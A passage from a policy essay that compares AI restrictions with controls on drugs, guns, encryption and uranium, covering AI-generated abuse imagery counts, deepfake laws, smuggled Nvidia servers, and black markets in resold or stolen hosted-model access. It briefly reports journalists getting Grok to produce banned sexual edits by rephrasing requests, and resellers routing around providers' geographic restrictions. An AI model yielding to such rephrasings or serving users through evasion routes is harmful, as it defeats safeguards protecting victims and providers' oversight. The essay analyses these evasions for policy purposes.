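The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports a 265-fold jump in videos in a year. Changes in reporting habits can hardly explain an increase that large, so people almost certainly made many more videos. If the total of 8,029 includes the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, and the material shifted from still images to video while the total grew modestly. The counts also do not show how many victims or offenders there were. IWF's *AI-generated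 Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child.

Newer figures come from Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline to let under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The rate has roughly doubled, though some of the images may not involve AI and more children may have heard of the service. These reports are a more direct measure of harm than a count of files, because each comes from a child who knows about the image.

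Restricting popular sites seems to have done little to stop committed offenders from using AI to make sexual material depicting minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors on Civitai, which blocked and removed them, but the number of such videos still rose sharply in 2025. Offenders can make this material privately with modified open-weight models.

### Laws against sharing, making and supplying

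Until recently, most laws on sexual deepfakes dealt with sharing them. The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove an image when the victim asks. Platforms had a year to prepare, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end before the requirement took effect. Removal requests may not help much on some sites. Posts on 4chan often disappear within days, before anyone can act on a request, and Website A appears to have no removal process.

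AI Forensics criticises an EU directive for requiring countries to punish the maker of a sexual deepfake only if he makes it accessible to many people. British law also covers creating one, so X promised to block such edits in the UK. Thubron reports that journalists at The Verge could still produce them there with free accounts, often just by rephrasing the request. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely in January 2026.

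The EU has banned AI systems for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. The ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is too early to know whether the ban reduces harm.

Compliance will be easiest to check. Testers in several EU countries, and others outside the EU for comparison, could repeat the Reuters experiment each month with photos of themselves. The ban will probably have the most effect on companies with customers and offices in Europe, and the least on anonymous offshore sites and models people have already downloaded. Users may also get around national blocks, as many Italians tried to when they lost access to ChatGPT. Website B's administrators already encourage visitors to use a VPN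 in response to British age checks.

The effect on victims will take longer to measure, and police figures could be misleading because publicity about a new law often leads more people to report a crime. Researchers could get a better measure from an anonymous survey each year, asking teenagers inside and outside the EU whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them and who did it. If the ban mainly deters casual users, fakes by classmates should become rarer in the EU than elsewhere, even if the number of celebrity deepfakes online stays the same.

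## Which findings about commodities carry over to chips, hosted models and weights

The evidence on drugs and guns comes from goods that somebody has to make, transport and hand over. AI chips are goods of this kind, model weights are not, and hosted access falls in between. A finding about cocaine may therefore apply to one kind of AI restriction but not another.

### How the goods differ

| Property | Drugs | Guns | Chips | Hosted access | Published weights |
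|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's use reduce another's supply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when servers are full | No |
| Cost of a further copy | Making and smuggling it | Making it | Tens of thousands of dollars | Chip time for each request | Almost nothing |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, only the ammunition | No, but they become outdated | Yes, chip time | No |
| Ease of detection | Moderate | Moderate | Easy for a huge cluster, hard for a few chips | Easy for the provider, unless a reseller hides the user | Very hard for private copies |
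| Can anyone withdraw it later? | Users soon finish what they have | Only by collecting guns | Only by seizing chips | Yes, within hours | No |
| Number of producers | Many | Many | Very few | Few at the frontier | Few can train a model, anyone can copy it |
| Change in cost over time | No steady rapid fall | Little | Steady fall for the same computing power | Rapid fall for the same ability | Rapid fall for the same ability |
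| Value to defenders | Little, apart from medical use | Some, but disputed | High | High | High |

The first two rows matter most. Published weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. If police seize 90% of a country's cocaine, only 10% is left, but if they delete 90% of the copies of a published model, people can soon restore the supply by copying one of the remaining files.

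Drug users have to keep buying, which gives the police repeated chances to interrupt the supply. Guns and chips last for years, so new controls on their sale work slowly, as gun permit laws presumably do. Weights don't wear out, although newer models outperform them.

The number of producers matters differently for model weights than for drugs, because weights can be copied for free and a single publisher can supply the whole world. Suppose ten developers can each build a certain model, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it within a year (invented figures). The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If a law stops seven of them, the chance is still 49%. Stopping seven of ten equal cocaine producers would cut output by 70%, at least until the others expanded.

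Falling costs weaken a restriction even if enforcement stays the same, and the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen far faster than the price of any drug or gun. Gomes cites estimates of a 9-fold to 900-fold drop each year, depending on the test.

Misuse is easier to detect and access is easier to withdraw when a model is hosted, because the provider sees each request and can close an account. Chips are harder to monitor in small numbers than in large ones. A single server fits in a van, but 100,000 H100s can draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to hide.

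The value to defenders matters because cutting off a model that finds software flaws also affects the people who repair those flaws. Paramedics who treat overdoses lose nothing when heroin is cut off. Guns are a partial exception among the commodities, since people also buy them for protection.

### Six findings and where they apply

| Finding | Drugs | Guns | Chips | Hosted access | Published weights |
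|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity raises price and sellers' revenue | Likely in the short run | Uncertain | Price yes, revenue plausible | Not for models on general sale | No |
| Sellers fight over routes | Yes, where armed groups compete | Guns mostly make other fights deadlier | Unlikely | No | No |
| Production moves | Yes | Buyers turn to other places | Slowly | Users can change provider | One foreign publisher is enough |
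| Users switch to a more dangerous substitute | Sometimes | Usually to a less deadly weapon | Mostly to weaker chips | Sometimes to unmonitored models | Little evidence |
| Casual users give up | Some do | Yes, if they have to wait | Hardly relevant | Yes, unless resale is easy | Some, if popular sites remove files |
| A temporary cut saves lives | Yes, without a deadly substitute | Probably | Only if defenders use the time | The same, except for impulsive misuse | Only a delay before publication can help |

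Most of the conclusions about AI are predictions based on the properties of chips, hosted models and weights. The best direct evidence concerns chip prices, the resale of hosted access and casual users of image generators.

### What smugglers earn from scarce chips

The price of Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight Blackwell chips, has risen sharply in China:

| Date | Asking price in China |
|---|---|
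| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan |
| Late November 2026 | About 20 million yuan |

The first figure comes from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The next three come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The last comes from The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post article. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts the November price at five to six times the US price.

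Leaky controls do not necessarily raise prices. In 2024, GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* relayed a report that renting restricted Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. Sources told Reuters that the price of a B300 server jumped only after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026 and the supply of smuggled servers shrank. They also mentioned strong demand from Chinese technology companies, so scarcity does not explain the whole increase.

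A fivefold increase in price raises revenue unless sales fall by 80% or more. Nobody has published sales figures, but the growth in margins suggests a strong incentive to smuggle. In late 2025 a B300 server cost roughly $70,000 more in China than in the United States. By late November the difference was about $2.45 million, 35 times as much. Even if smugglers sold 90% fewer servers, their total gross margin would have more than tripled. If earlier resale prices were one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, as Epoch AI estimates, the margin per server rose only 5-fold to 10-fold, and a 90% fall in sales would have halved the total margin or left it about the same.

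Part of the margin also has to cover bribes, middlemen and confiscated servers, and buyers may not pay the asking price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports a trader's claim that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. This is possible, since it would take about six servers a month at the November margin. But nobody has verified the claim, and many of the advertisers may be scammers.

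The revenue result has a limit. A Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that prices go up if the US government or Nvidia cuts supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low and his business suffers. Demand becomes elastic once buyers start switching to substitutes. A company that can't pay $3 million for a server can rent one or buy older chips, so the cost of an AI ability probably hasn't risen as much as the price of a B300. If it had, the delay formula would give a delay of nearly a year, assuming costs fall 6-fold a year.

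None of this applies to published weights. Suppose a government bans a model and someone starts to sell copies for $1,000. The first buyer can copy the entire product and sell it for $500, or give it away. Unlike a cocaine buyer, who uses up the drug and comes back for more, every buyer of weights is a potential competitor. The price therefore soon falls towards the cost of a download, and sellers earn no extra revenue.

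A thief with the only stolen copy of a model's unpublished weights could charge a great deal for it, at least until a buyer leaked it. People can also charge for the skill and chip time needed to use weights, as deepfake makers do when they take paid requests.

### Stolen accounts and cut-price access

Access to hosted models is also sold on a large black market. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese developers can buy access through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass the developers' requests to Claude. Qian found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that resellers usually charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Their customers include professors, students and hobbyists. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

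Banned goods usually cost more than legal ones, but resold access to hosted models is cheaper than legal access because somebody else often pays for the computing. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes a trade mostly in China that relies on abused free trials and sometimes stolen credit cards. Resellers also exploit discounts and split subscriptions. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

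Outright theft of AI access is also common enough to support its own marketplaces. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes one that sold hijacked access to over 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found stolen accounts on sale for 70% to 90% off, and reports that victims received bills of $25,000 and nearly $1 million. Okta sells protection against stolen logins, so it has an interest in publicising such cases. But in *Free tokens for sale*, Okta judges the English-language criminal trade to be much smaller than the Chinese-language grey market.

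This resembles what Goldstein called economic compulsive crime, in which users rob people to pay for drugs, except that here the reseller steals and the account holder gets the bill. Qian also describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 in an earlier black market for accounts with the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. Criminals could reuse a face or document collected this way to open a bank account in that person's name, though how often they do so is unknown.

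Some resellers dilute the product, as drug dealers do. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services and tested three in depth. It compared answers from 24 model connections with the characteristic answers of the official models, and 11 did not match. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

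Dilution makes the black market less useful to an attacker, who may pay for a strong model and get a weak one. Dilution is more dangerous for an honest user, such as a doctor who relies on the model's answers. The audit covers too few services to show how common it is.

Banning accounts does little to stop the trade, because resellers can set up replacements within hours. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly get access to a leading model through a reseller, and that the provider would see only the reseller's address. This is a serious problem for identity checks but less serious for filters, because the provider still receives the request and can refuse it regardless of who sent it. But when an offender spreads a harmful project over many accounts, each request may look innocent.

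These prices are for models that people in most countries can buy legally, so they do not show what a stolen account for one of the restricted cyber models would cost. Such an account could well cost more than the official price. The resale market is good evidence that people evade controls on hosted access, but nobody has counted the attacks it made possible.

### Why there are no battles over chip routes

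The trade in smuggled chips has some of the conditions that lead to violence in the drug trade. The goods are extremely valuable, sellers can't rely on American courts, and fraud is common. 财经杂志 followed a broker who went to Shenzhen in August to look for B300 servers. He found 40 or 50 other people waiting outside a hotel where a seller was supposedly staying, and every one he asked was a middleman. After two months he had not completed a deal.

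Chip smuggling seems to lack territory worth fighting for. A cartel that controls a border town can tax or rob everyone who brings drugs through it. But chips can travel as ordinary freight through any of several countries, so a smuggler who loses one port can use another without fighting for it. Selling the chips is legal in China, so a dealer there can store them in a warehouse and go to the police if someone steals them. Shenzhen traders also have some protection because they take payment before showing a buyer the goods.

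Someone may well kill over a $3 million server, and journalists investigating prices might not hear about it. Groups seem much less likely to fight a war for control of the trade. The drug trade is not always violent either, as Morocco and Turkey show, so a peaceful chip trade would not be unusual.

Resellers of hosted access have even less to fight over, because they can work from anywhere and a seller who drove out a rival would soon face another. Published weights give sellers no route to control and no regular customers to keep. The extra harm from AI black markets is therefore more likely to be fraud, theft and perhaps blackmail than murder.

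### New suppliers, substitutes and delays

Coca growing moved from Peru to Colombia within a few years, but chip production can't move that fast because a new producer needs advanced equipment and high-bandwidth memory, both of which the US government also restricts. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that large Chinese technology companies are rushing to buy Huawei's chips, but Huawei still makes few. Data centres are easier to relocate. In November Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A halt in shipments would give Chinese customers a reason to look for computing power elsewhere.

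Buyers who can't get the best chips mostly turn to worse ones. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that they were adapting gaming cards and that their demand had tripled the price of servers with five-year-old A100 chips, to as much as $82,000. Others rented servers. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, so the purchase price of 7 million yuan would have covered about three years' rent. Neither substitute is more dangerous than buying the best chips, whereas heroin was more dangerous than the OxyContin it replaced.

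Among the substitutes for hosted models, an unmonitored private copy of an open-weight model most resembles heroin. But heroin killed people who took it, whereas a private copy is more dangerous than a hosted model only when the user is someone a provider would have stopped. Many people also don't consider open-weight models equivalent to hosted ones. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* found that academics and engineers in China preferred Claude for writing code, even though they could download capable Chinese models for free.

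The resale market also qualifies the finding that casual users give up easily. Many of Grok's users probably stopped making sexual images once the feature cost money. But a Chinese student can easily get around the restrictions on Claude by buying access in a familiar payment app at a fraction of the official price. Restrictions probably deter casual users only until someone sells a convenient way around them. Such a service needs steady demand, which is more likely for coding help than for bikini images made as a joke.

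A temporary cut in the drug supply can save lives immediately, because fewer people inject and so fewer overdose. A temporary restriction on AI may also prevent impulsive misuse. An angry teenager who can't make a fake picture of a classmate this week may have lost interest by next week. An organised group of hackers can wait six months, so the delay prevents later attacks only if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

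### Encryption and the 1990s export controls

Encryption software is a closer precedent for weights. It scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the mid-1990s American companies generally sold foreign customers browsers with 40-bit keys, while domestic customers could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using computers at his research institute and elsewhere.

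The controls did not keep strong encryption from people determined to get it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, other protesters wore T-shirts with encryption code on them.

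Because of the controls, strong encryption became a standard feature of American products sold abroad several years later than it otherwise would have. Criminals could download PGP, but ordinary customers used whatever encryption came with their browser. The controls therefore mostly affected people who weren't trying to hide from the police. Casual users gave up strong encryption, as they do other restricted goods, but in this case giving it up made them less safe.

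The government retreated in stages. Investigators dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging him. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated the right to free speech, but it then agreed to rehear the case and the ruling never became final. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption after a review.

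The restriction was meant to help American intelligence agencies, but it left a flaw that anyone could still exploit 15 years after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export version, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using it.

The PGP case is a good precedent for a ban on weights that people have already published, but a weaker one for weights that a developer still keeps private. One programmer could write PGP at home, but training a leading model takes a huge computing cluster, so a rule could target a few large companies. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, whereas a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

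The Knight essay describes another attempt from the same decade to control information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Congress accepted that it could punish intent even if it could not keep the instructions scarce. A similar law for AI would punish someone who altered a model to help a fraudster, but not the model's original publisher.

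### What chips and uranium have in common

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that bombs need, and raising that share to weapons grade takes large, specialised plants. Inspectors can count the enrichment machines, weigh the material and test surfaces for traces of it. Unlike model weights, enriched uranium cannot be sent over the internet.

Chips share several of these features: they are physical, only a handful of companies can make the best ones, and production depends on equipment from a few suppliers. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no such bottleneck seems right for running small models but too strong for training the largest ones, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Toner makes a similar distinction, and considers export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

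Chips also differ from uranium in a way that matters for enforcement. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium to explode, but computing power has no such threshold. A developer with half as many chips can often train the same model in about twice the time, as long as the chips have enough memory between them. If inspectors miss a small stock of uranium, it may be too little for a bomb, but a small stock of chips is useful immediately.

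Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian buyers, and most of them run reactors that governments already supervise. Chips have millions of legitimate users, so illegal shipments are much easier to hide among legal ones, and strict controls are much more expensive. Even controlling uranium has taken an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight essay.

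The most important difference is that chips produce a file of model weights, while enrichment plants produce enriched uranium, which is as scarce and physical as the uranium they start with. A country that gives up its uranium stock no longer has it. If inspectors shut down a cluster of chips after it has trained a model, the weights still exist and their owner can publish them. Chip controls therefore have to work before training ends, because afterward they can only limit how much people use the model.

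### How far free weights depend on chips

The best argument for treating AI like a commodity is that running a model takes chips, electricity and time, even though copying it is free. Someone who downloads the weights of a very large model may not own a machine that can run it, and even a well-equipped criminal can't run a million copies at once. On this view, controls on chips limit the use of weights, as controls on ammunition might limit the use of guns.

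How much this matters depends on whether the harm grows with the number of attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that each break-in attempt takes two chip-hours and has an independent 1% chance of success. An offender with eight chips can make 96 attempts a day, which gives him a 62% chance of at least one success after a day and 99.9% after a week. If he needs only one success, having 10,000 chips would save him only a few days. If he wants to rob as many victims as possible, 10,000 chips would let him make 1,250 times as many attempts.

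Scarce chips are therefore a weak protection against harms that need only a few runs of a model, such as sexual deepfakes of a classmate, a targeted phishing campaign or a single working exploit. Help with a biological weapon is another example, because the difficult part is the laboratory work, not the number of questions a person can ask. In AISI's tests, using an open-weight model to run a full-length simulated attack on a company network cost $46, which would hardly deter anyone prepared to carry out such an attack.

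The limit matters more for mass surveillance, or for a group that wants thousands of AI agents to search most of the world's software for flaws at once. It also matters for training a new leading model. Ferreira notes that training at the frontier takes thousands of B300s, but other chips can run models, so people buying computing power for everyday use have more substitutes.

Criminals can also steal chip time. Hackread compares hijacking an AI system to tapping a neighbour's water pipe to run a car wash. The thief doesn't need a licence or a smuggler, because somebody else has already bought the chips. Providers tend to notice a sudden large bill, so theft probably suits short bursts of activity better than a permanent, large-scale operation.

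Falling costs also relax the physical limit. If the cost of running a given model falls ninefold each year, the slowest rate that Gomes cites, then in a little over three years eight chips' worth of spending will buy as many attempts as 10,000 chips' worth does now. At a 40-fold annual fall, which Gomes gives as typical for middling tests, it would take about two years. Those rates come from a period of unusually fast progress and may not last. They also include price cuts that a black-market buyer in Shenzhen would not have received.

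Gomes wants to make the physical limit more useful by building controls into the chips. A chip could record its activity in a form inspectors can verify, and refuse to run very large jobs that lacked approval. Developers could then publish weights freely while governments supervised only the largest operations. This would target the harms for which scale matters without affecting a hospital with one server. It would not affect chips already in use, and the A100s on sale in Shenzhen show that older chips can stay valuable for at least five years.
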